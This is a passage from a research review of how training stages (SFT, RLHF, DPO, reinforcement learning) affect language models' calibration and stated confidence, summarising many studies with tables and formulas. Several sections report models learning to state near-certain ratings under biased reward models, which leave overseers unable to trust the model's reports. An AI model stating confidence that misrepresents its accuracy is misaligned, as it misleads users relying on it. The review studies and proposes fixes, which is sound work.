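The models' output probabilities contained useful information about their errors, but their ordinary explanations conveyed little of it to readers. Readers were also overconfident in the multiple-choice answers. Some of that overconfidence comes from the study's design. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and readers had no way of knowing that the resulting set was unusually hard. The two models answered only 55% and 50% of these questions correctly. On the trivia questions, GPT-4o mini's P(True) was somewhat too low, another exception to the general pattern.

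In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Readers trusted the answers more with each step up in stated certainty. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. A user who asks for an explanation may therefore trust the answer more without better reason, whatever happens to the model's own confidence rating.

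Better wording helped readers judge the model's answers. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, with "not sure" for low confidence and "sure" for high, readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, probably because few readers knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

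### The missing comparison

These studies describe finished products, so they can't show which stage of training made a model sound certain. The developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini don't release the base versions of their current models. Comparing successive releases doesn't identify the stage either, because developers change the data, model size and several stages of training at once.

Zhang and colleagues did include base versions of their open-weight models. In matched pairs, the instruction-tuned models' stated scores were much less well calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models. However, the base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models only received an instruction about the format. The researchers' own tests showed that the scores in such examples change the scores a model gives. They call their analysis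 diagnostic, not causal, and "instruction-tuned" covers all of post-training, not just RLHF.

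## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

The usual account is that pretraining leaves a model fairly well calibrated and that alignment training makes its calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, for example, write that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. But most of the evidence concerns token probabilities, which can become worse calibrated without any change in the confidence ratings a model states. Many comparisons also set a base model against a finished chat model, combining the effects of SFT, RLHF and any other steps in between. The term "instruction tuning" is also ambiguous, because some papers use it for SFT alone and others for all of post-training.

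The table sorts the main comparisons by the training they test and the kind of confidence they measure. Only one, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), tests the effect of preference training alone on stated confidence. It compares models before and after DPO, and before and after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF.

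| Training tested | Token probability or sampled answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From base model to RLHF or chat model | Anthropic's early models, GPT-4, Llama 2, six recent open models | The same six open models |
| SFT | LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3, which Lin and colleagues trained to state its accuracy |
| PPO after SFT | LLaMA-7B | Leng and colleagues' models |
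| DPO | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B | Leng and colleagues' models |
| Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B | The models in *CALIBER* |

### Early tests of token probabilities

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models they had made by training the base models from their main experiments with RLHF. The RLHF models' token probabilities looked badly calibrated, but flattening them with a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired calibration on three different evaluations. This temperature scaling raises each probability to the power of 0.4 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. With two options, 99% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 71%.

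This repair is a clue to what RLHF had done. In theory, RLHF multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap / β). A temperature of 2.5 undoes that exactly if RLHF has raised the original odds to the power of 2.5, which requires

$$\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta} = 1.5\,\log(\text{original odds})$$

The reward would then have to be higher for answers that the base model considered more likely. A base probability of 70% would become 89%. If the reward had favoured answers for reasons unrelated to their original probability, no single temperature could have undone the change. A single temperature worked, which suggests that RLHF mostly exaggerated the base model's existing preferences and preserved much of the information about its uncertainty.

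Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), temperature scaling also improved the calibration of two models trained with DPO, a different training method, although further fine-tuning designed to improve calibration worked better.

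Plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show that GPT-4's token probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training, and later papers often cite this as evidence that RLHF harms calibration. Worse answers are an unlikely cause, because the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from human exams. But the plots don't show how much of the change was due to RLHF rather than SFT, and OpenAI gave no details of the training method beyond saying that it had used RLHF.

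Tian and colleagues found a similar change in Llama 2 70B, whose chat version generally had worse-calibrated token probabilities than its base version. Meta trained the chat version with both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects either.

Post-training can also make a model's uncertainty worse at identifying errors. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. In one condition, all 12 answers were to the same wording of the question. In another, they sampled two answers to each of six paraphrases. The table gives the AUROC.

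| Samples | TriviaQA: base, chat | Natural Questions: base, chat |
|---|---|---|
| 12 answers to one wording | 0.875, 0.792 | 0.778, 0.681 |
| 2 answers to each of six wordings | 0.881, 0.836 | 0.779, 0.731 |

With one wording, the chat model's AUROC was 0.08 to 0.10 lower than the base model's. Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but recovered about half of the AUROC the chat model had lost. A chat model may keep giving the same answer to one wording but a different answer to another, so some of its uncertainty shows up only when the wording changes.

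This is compatible with a temperature adjustment working. If a model gives its answer to one question a probability of 99% and its answer to another 95%, the probabilities still rank the two answers, but all 12 samples will often match for both questions. Cox and colleagues sampled the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6, which makes repeated answers more common and may have widened the gap between the two versions.

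### Which step does the damage

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration at each step of training, starting from LLaMA-7B, an early open base model. The three tests were predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. All three used token probability as the measure of confidence.

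For SFT, the researchers compared two sets of example responses. A GPT model generated the first, Alpaca, from 175 example tasks, and volunteers wrote the second, OpenAssistant. The researchers cut the sets to the same size and trained on each for three passes. SFT generally made calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, and the damage usually grew with each pass. It was smaller with LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters.

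Harm from SFT can be consistent with the theory, even though SFT minimizes log loss. Log loss favours matching the frequencies in the training data, and a small set of chat responses differs a great deal from the text in these tests. A model that sees the same responses three times can also lower its loss by memorizing them, which can make it too confident on new text. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its responses are so alike. Their pretraining tests fit this explanation, since longer training on a huge and varied body of text generally improved calibration.

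They then applied PPO to the model they had trained on Alpaca and found no significant further damage, even after three passes. This is some evidence that SFT does more harm than RLHF, but the comparison is biased in RLHF's favour. PPO updated only LoRA's added parameters, a restriction that had already reduced the damage from SFT. The model was also poorly calibrated before PPO began, so there was less left to damage. GPT-4, not people, ranked the responses used to train the reward model, so the experiment didn't test the effect of human preferences.

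Nakkiran and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Mistral-7B, which was much worse calibrated after DPO than after SFT alone. So neither step is always responsible for poor calibration. SFT can preserve or worsen calibration, depending on the data and the number of passes, and the effect of preference training may depend just as much on how developers carry it out.

### Stated ratings in RLHF models

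Tian and colleagues' main finding was that a chat model with badly calibrated probabilities can still give useful confidence ratings. They compared stated ratings with agreement among sampled answers in all five of their chat models. The table gives the ECE, computed with squared gaps, first for agreement among ten answers and then for the rating given with a single best guess.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
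|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068 | 0.256, 0.234 | 0.451, 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024 | 0.219, 0.201 | 0.445, 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049 | 0.216, 0.265 | 0.432, 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204 | 0.409, 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151, 0.071 | 0.266, 0.196 | 0.405, 0.386 |

The stated rating had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 12 of the 15 cases. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to state their confidence by picking from a list of phrases that included "Almost certain" and "Likely", they chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions, than on the two ordinary sets of factual questions. The difference was larger for GPT-4.

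These results complicate the claim that RLHF suppresses uncertainty, which could mean three things. The first is that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, and the tests of token probabilities support this. The second is that RLHF erases the model's information about which answers are doubtful. Chat models give lower confidence ratings on harder questions, which is evidence against this. The third is that RLHF trains models to state high ratings. The change in token probabilities doesn't show this, because a model draws its answer and its rating from different distributions.

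However, Tian and colleagues didn't ask any base model for a rating, so their results show which signal to prefer in a finished chat model but not whether RLHF had made the stated ratings better or worse. The advantage of stated ratings was also mostly in their overall level of confidence. The paper's AUC, which reflects both ranking and accuracy, was higher for the stated rating in only 8 of the 15 cases. For Claude 1, sampled agreement did better on all three question sets.

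### Six models with and without the chat format

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares the stated confidence ratings of base and chat models. The researchers tested small and large versions (4 to 70 billion parameters) of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format (the markers that divide a conversation into user and model turns), they tested each chat model twice, once with the chat format and once with the same plain prompt as the base model.

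They measured confidence in four ways. For token probability, they read the probability of each answer letter. For the other three measures, they showed the model each of the four options in turn and either read P(True) or asked for its confidence in that option, as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table averages the results over the six models. The averages in the last three columns are calculated from the individual results.

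| Version | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of P(True) | ECE of stated percentage | ECE of stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

Tuning raised the ECE of token probability by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7, so a tuned model remains miscalibrated even when researchers prompt it as if it were a base model. The effect varied widely between models. From the base version to the tuned version with the chat format, ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

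The paper describes the token-probability scores as covering all four options, but they appear to cover only the chosen one. With the chat format, Gemma 3 4B had 58% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.416, but at that accuracy a Brier score averaged over all four options couldn't be higher than about 0.36. If the scores cover only the chosen answer, average accuracy and ECE suggest that the tuned models gave their answers a probability of about 95% but got 73% right.

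Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after tuning. ECE was higher for both percentages and phrases in all six models, with or without the chat format. This is the most direct evidence so far that post-training as a whole worsens the calibration of stated confidence.

But the base models' ratings were already poor before tuning made them worse, unlike their token probabilities, which had been good. Because one option in four is right, a model that rated every option 25% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. The base models' percentages had an average Brier score of 0.342, and only Llama 3.1 70B did better than a constant 25%. The ratings may have been poor because base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they may not produce a meaningful percentage when asked for one.

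Rating all four options also makes this test quite different from ordinary use, where a user asks only about the answer the model has chosen. A model that rates its chosen answer sensibly but rates the three alternatives too highly will be poorly calibrated on this test. That may explain why the tuned models' percentages had a much higher ECE than P(True), whereas GPT-3.5's stated ratings were better calibrated than its true/false replies in Tian and colleagues' experiments. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show directly whether tuning made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

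### Ratings of a model's own answers

The same researchers also measured how much the tuned models overrate answers that appear to be their own. The table shows how many percentage points higher average confidence was when an answer appeared in the model's turn rather than in the user's message.

| Models and questions | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, MMLU with options | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
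| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, GSM8K | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, TruthfulQA | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU with options | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On MMLU with options, the ratings of a question's four options added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers were in the model's turn. Moving the answers to the user's message lowered the totals to between 135% and 243%, still above 100%. For stated percentages, the effect of the move was 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B but only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

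Models rated an answer higher when it appeared to be their own than when it came from the user, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply tended to agree with users. The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. That inference would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, but on MMLU with options, the researchers supplied every option, including ones the model would have rejected. In the clearest cases, models correctly rated a wrong answer near zero when it came from the user, but as high as 60% when it appeared to be their own.

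This effect could explain some of the high ratings users see in ordinary chats, and users can reduce it by pasting the answer into a new message. The effect doesn't show what RLHF contributes, because the developers of all six models combined several kinds of post-training, and SFT alone could teach a model to treat the text in its own turn as reliable.

### Three training methods on the same data

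Controlled experiments can separate the effects of training methods by applying each one to the same model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data separately with SFT, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same question. The data came from seven benchmark tasks, including trivia, grade-school math and sorting news articles by topic. It also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct.

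For the four tasks with fixed options, confidence was the probability of the chosen option divided by the total probability of all the options. For the other three, it was a version of P(True), the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Both measures are based on token probabilities. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
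|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly worked best, on both calibration and ranking. The paper's summary says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both lowered ECE compared with the starting model. Xie and colleagues attribute this to better accuracy. That explanation fits GRPO well, since its accuracy rose by 2.4 points and its ECE fell by 2.8, but it fits DPO less well, since accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6. DPO did lower AUROC, but nearly all of that fall came from GSM8K, where the model got only 6% of the answers wrong.

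The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how a first round affects a well-calibrated model. It does show that SFT can repair calibration afterwards. This fits the theory, since log loss on correct "Yes" and "No" labels trains the model for almost exactly what the researchers later measured.

SFT also made the confidence values easier to use for deciding when to look up information. In one test, the model looked up supporting text for a trivia question whenever its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31% for the starting model, because most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 100%. After SFT, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the SFT model looked up text for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the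 accuracy gain from looking up text for all of them.

The SFT that helped here was very different from the SFT that did harm in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Xie and colleagues trained the model on the tasks they tested, so the results may not carry over to tasks outside the training data. For math and trivia, they used correct responses that the model itself had written. When they trained it on the original GSM8K solutions instead, its accuracy on those problems fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. The experiment also provides little evidence about human preferences, because it used benchmark tasks, not people's judgments of chat responses.

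### Confidence before and after a chain of thought

Reinforcement learning can also make confidence worse at one point in a response and better at another. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same math problems:

- The SFT version learned from correct chains of thought written by a larger reasoning model.
- The reinforcement learning version wrote its own chains and got a reward when the final answer was right.
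- The distillation version also wrote its own chains, but learned to match the probabilities that the larger model gave to each token.

They measured how sharply the model's next-token distribution was peaked. If $V_k$ is the set of the *k* most likely next tokens, the confidence at that point is

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{v \in V_k} \log p(v)$$

With *k* = 2, the measure is 0.69 for two tokens at 50% each and 2.31 for one at 99% and one at 1%. It reflects token probabilities, not the probability that the answer is right, so it can help rank answers, but researchers can't calculate an ECE from it directly.

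Before the model wrote anything, Li and colleagues used its confidence in the first token to predict whether it would solve the problem. For this test, they counted a problem as solved if the most common answer among many chains of reasoning was right. After the model had finished, they averaged its confidence over each chain and compared a vote among all the chains with a vote among the most confident tenth. The table averages the results over four sets of math problems.

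| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy of a vote among all chains | Accuracy of a vote among the most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the least informative confidence before reasoning and the most informative after it. Selecting its most confident reasoning chains raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while doing the same for the SFT and distillation versions lowered their accuracy by about 5 points each.

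An AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance: first-token confidence was usually higher on problems the model went on to fail than on problems it solved. A user who knew about this reversal could flip the ranking and get an AUROC of 0.68, higher than any other version in the table. But the first token of a chain often begins a stock phrase, so its probability may reflect how the model opens a solution more than how hard the problem is. Two of the four sets also have only 30 problems each, so their individual AUROCs are imprecise.

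On one of those sets, the researchers tracked confidence over the course of each chain. In the reinforcement learning version, right and wrong chains had similar confidence at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. In the distillation version, right chains started with higher confidence, but wrong ones later overtook them. Averaging confidence over a whole chain can mix a useful signal with a misleading one. When the researchers used only the last 40% of each chain from the reinforcement learning version, a vote among the most confident 5% of chains reached 63.5% accuracy. They chose the 40% portion using one of the four test sets, so the result on that set isn't fully independent.

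These results don't show that reinforcement learning improves the confidence ratings a model states after reasoning. In *CALIBER*, stated ratings on math were almost useless for finding errors after training with the same kind of reward for right answers. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that reinforcement learning can leave useful information in a model's token probabilities without training the model to state it.

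To find out which training step changes a model's stated confidence, researchers need the versions saved after each step, and a few developers publish them. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, two open model families with versions saved after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If researchers asked each version to rate the same answers with the same prompt, better answers or a different format could not explain a change in the ratings.

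## What raters and reward models favour, and what happens when the reward changes

RLHF could make a language model sound certain if raters prefer confident responses, the reward model learns that preference, and reinforcement learning passes it on to the language model. Different studies have tested each step.

### What human raters favour

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a response's tone affects how people judge it. They had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the models to write assertively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they didn't, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second group marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive it sounded. The researchers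 also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

The crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, with more missed in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. So raters are more likely to miss a false statement if it sounds sure. The crowdworkers also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. However, the researchers knew what they were testing for and acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

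RLHF usually trains on overall preferences rather than lists of errors. In a separate experiment, refusing to answer lowered a response's overall quality rating the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but that alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, because better responses may also sound more assertive. With the hidden instructions, which provide better evidence, cautious responses got the lowest quality ratings and assertive ones rated only slightly above ordinary ones.

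Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging, because the cautious instruction changed the content of the models' answers as well as their wording. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, Cohere's Command model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin. A rater could mark that answer down for giving the wrong recipe, even if they didn't mind the hedging.

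Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar bias in four public preference datasets, one of them synthetic. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatic ones.

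Raters therefore showed a small bias against hedges but no preference for emphatic certainty. They chose about 47% of the responses that contained a hedge. The comparison doesn't control for accuracy, and hedged answers may well be worse.

### Penalizing doubt or rewarding certainty

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply.

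| Opening words | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The answer is" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I think it's" | −1.86 |

Plain openings scored highest, 3.21 points above emphatic ones, which in turn scored 2.68 points above hedged ones. This reward model therefore does not simply reward certainty. According to the reward formula from the theory section, with β = 1, training on these scores would produce a model that mostly states its answers plainly. The odds of a plain opening over an emphatic one would be multiplied by about 25, and over a hedged one by about 360.

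But a penalty on hedges can look like a preference for certainty when the model can't give a plain answer. If a user asks a model to express how sure it is, the model has to choose between emphatic and hedged wording, and the same scores would multiply the odds of emphatic over hedged wording by about 15.

This could explain what Zhou and colleagues found when they tested three versions of GPT-3 with prompts that mostly asked for reasoning or an expression of certainty. The base version and the version after supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version used more emphatic phrases. A numerical rating also leaves no option to answer plainly, without expressing a level of confidence, so a reward model that penalizes low numbers favours high ones.

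However, the scores are weak evidence about complete responses. The openings contained no answer, so their scores could not reflect accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also tested only one reward model, released in 2023 or earlier.

### High and low ratings on the same response

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour high confidence ratings. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses in which one is better than the other. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then attached a random rating to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). In one example, a sensible answer about how to clean a car thoroughly ends with "Confidence: 2."

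In the most informative conditions, they compared a response with a copy that differed only in its rating. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, and a version of Tulu 2 7B trained with DPO, which can also score responses. Both consistently favoured the copy with the high rating, whether the response was the better or worse of its original pair. When the better response had a low rating and the worse one a high rating, both models favoured the worse response much more often than before.

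All the other reward models in the study showed the same tendency, though to different degrees. The tendency was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction that explained the rating scale. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may be different in current reward models.

Favouring a high rating makes sense when the response is good but is a problem when the response is bad, although the worse response of a pair isn't always wrong.

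The source of the preference is less clear. Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models generally lack confidence ratings. Human raters therefore probably didn't teach these models that "9" is better than "2". The models may have generalized from the bias against hedges, or from text in which high scores accompany good work. As a control, researchers could attach numbers with an unrelated meaning, such as "Page: 9" or "Page: 2", to see whether the models simply favour larger numbers.

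### Ratings before and after preference training

Leng and colleagues first tested whether preference training changes a model's confidence ratings by comparing published versions of Llama 3 8B before and after PPO, and of Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday knowledge questions, the models gave mostly top ratings after this training, whereas their ratings had covered more of the scale before it. The pattern was similar on five other question sets.

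They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO themselves and tested published DPO versions of both. The paper reports that PPO made calibration worse, but Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 tests. The table gives averages, calculated from the individual results on six question sets, for models that answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
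|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | 51.5% → 54.1% | 0.426 → 0.411 | 94.1% → 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 55.2% → 55.7% | 0.396 → 0.401 | 94.7% → 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 42.7% → 48.7% | 0.523 → 0.498 | 95.0% → 98.4% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 55.2% → 55.7% | 0.396 → 0.395 | 94.7% → 95.2% |

The two Llama rows start from different fine-tuned versions. The last column is roughly the average rating, because these models were overconfident almost everywhere. Preference training raised that figure in all four comparisons, but only by 0.5 to 3.4 points. Accuracy rose too, which is why ECE sometimes fell. Most of the overconfidence was there before preference training, when the models already gave ratings of about 95% on questions they got right only about half the time.

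### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues developed two corrections. PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers took pairs of responses and gave each response both a high rating *h* and a low rating *l*. If $y_c$ is the better response and $y_r$ the worse one, the reward model *R* learns by minimizing

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\bigr)\;-\;\log\sigma\bigl(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\bigr)$$

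The function σ converts each difference in reward into a probability. The first term is small when the better response scores higher with a high rating than with a low one, and the second is small when the worse response scores higher with a low rating than with a high one.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the rating from the response before the reward model sees it, which gives a score $\hat r$. It then compares that score with a running average of recent scores, Δ, and adjusts it using the rating *s*, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

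$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

The main experiments used *w* = 2. If a response scores 1.5 when the average is 1, a rating of 90% raises its reward to 1.9, and a rating of 10% lowers it to 1.1. If the response scores 0.5 instead, a rating of 90% lowers its reward to 0.1, and a rating of 10% raises it to 0.9.

Neither method requires labels showing which answers are right, so both can work on open-ended requests. But neither rewards a confidence rating for matching the true chance of being right. In PPO-C, the reward changes linearly with *s*, so the best rating is 100% for any response with an above-average expected score and 0% for any other, even if the true chance of being right is 70%. In PPO-M, the reward model is trained only on whether a high or a low rating should score better.

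Both methods add a request for a rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. The control is PPO on the same prompts with the original reward model. The table gives Llama 3 8B's averages over the same six question sets, again without reasoning.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 51.5% | 0.426 | 0.551 | 94.1% |
| PPO, no ratings requested | 54.1% | 0.411 | 0.545 | 95.2% |
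| PPO, ratings requested | 53.8% | 0.459 | 0.506 | 99.7% |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.375 | 0.556 | 91.9% |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.334 | 0.542 | 86.9% |

When the original reward model could score the ratings, Llama 3 learned to rate almost every answer 10 out of 10, so its ratings contained almost no information about which answers were right. With the same prompts and the corrected reward model, the average rating was about 8 points lower.

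That comparison doesn't fully isolate the original reward model's effect, because the corrected one rewards low ratings on worse responses. A weaker version of PPO-C is closer to a neutral control, because its reward model scores responses without their ratings, and the ratings then change the reward only slightly (*w* = 0.5). With this version, accuracy plus ECE was 94.9%, close to the 94.1% before PPO. This is good evidence that the original reward model's bias towards high ratings caused the rise to nearly 100%.

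The effect was much smaller in Mistral, where requesting ratings raised the sum only from 95.8% to 96.5%. Mistral had a different reward model, a lower learning rate and a KL penalty five times as strong, any of which could explain the difference. In both models, PPO without rating requests raised the sum by only about one point. A biased reward model can therefore have a large effect on ratings when training includes requests for them, but it has much less effect otherwise.

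The corrections mostly lowered the confidence ratings without making them more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. PPO-C reduced Llama 3's ECE by 0.08 compared with ordinary PPO but left its AUROC about the same. For Mistral, PPO-M reduced ECE from 0.401 to 0.327, while AUROC fell from 0.540 to 0.516. The corrections sometimes improved AUROC when the model reasoned first. On SciQ, for example, PPO-M raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.579 to 0.658.

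Adding the same comparisons of ratings to DPO worked better. On direct answers, it reduced Mistral's average ECE from 0.395 to 0.264 and raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.609. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reduced ECE only to 0.325 and didn't improve AUROC, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Rewarding an accurate rating

When researchers can check the answers, they can reward accurate ratings directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. Let *z* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the rating:

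$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability *p*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². An honest rating (*q* = *p*) therefore earns the most, as with the squared-error penalty in the theory section. That maximum is *p*², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, an honest rating earns 0.49 on average, and a rating of 95% earns about 0.43.

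RLCR needs the point for a right answer. With only the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and rating it 0%. The size of the penalty matters too. If RLCR used log loss for the rating, a model with a 50% chance of being right that rated its answer 50% would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the zero it would get for a surely wrong answer rated 0%.

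Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage. They removed some of the necessary passages so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They compared RLCR with training that rewarded only correct answers.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Six other question sets: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
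|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |

RLCR almost removed the calibration error on HotpotQA, with little loss of accuracy. Unlike most of Leng and colleagues' corrections, it also made the ratings much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. On the other question sets, AUROC was just as high, but the ratings were still substantially miscalibrated. On some of these sets, when the model answered the same question more than once, it also gave high ratings to several incompatible answers.

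The experiment also directly compares changing the prompt with changing the reward. The RLCR model normally analysed what might be wrong with its answer before rating it. Damani and colleagues tested both trained models with and without this analysis.

| Reward | ECE on HotpotQA: no analysis, analysis | ECE on other sets: no analysis, analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.39 |
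| RLCR | 0.09, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.21 |

Asking for an analysis helped in every case, but changing the reward helped far more. On HotpotQA, the analysis alone reduced ECE by 0.03, while the new reward without the analysis reduced it by 0.28. The RLCR model may still have benefited from writing analyses in training, even when told not to write one.

RLCR corrected overconfidence in a model that had never been through RLHF, so its success doesn't show that RLHF caused the overconfidence. Before RLCR, the model's accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to about 93%, so its confidence ratings were already very high. Text from pretraining could produce high ratings without any reward for them, and a reward for accurate ratings can correct them whatever their source.

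The same experiment gives some evidence that rewarding only right answers can make ratings worse. After that training, accuracy and ECE added up to 100%, and AUROC was no better than chance. But the reward didn't depend on the ratings, so it gave the model no direct incentive to raise them. The researchers also prompted the base model to include a rating in its response, whereas for the trained model they added a sentence after its answer that introduced the number. This difference may explain some of the rise in ratings.

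### Spreading out the ratings before training

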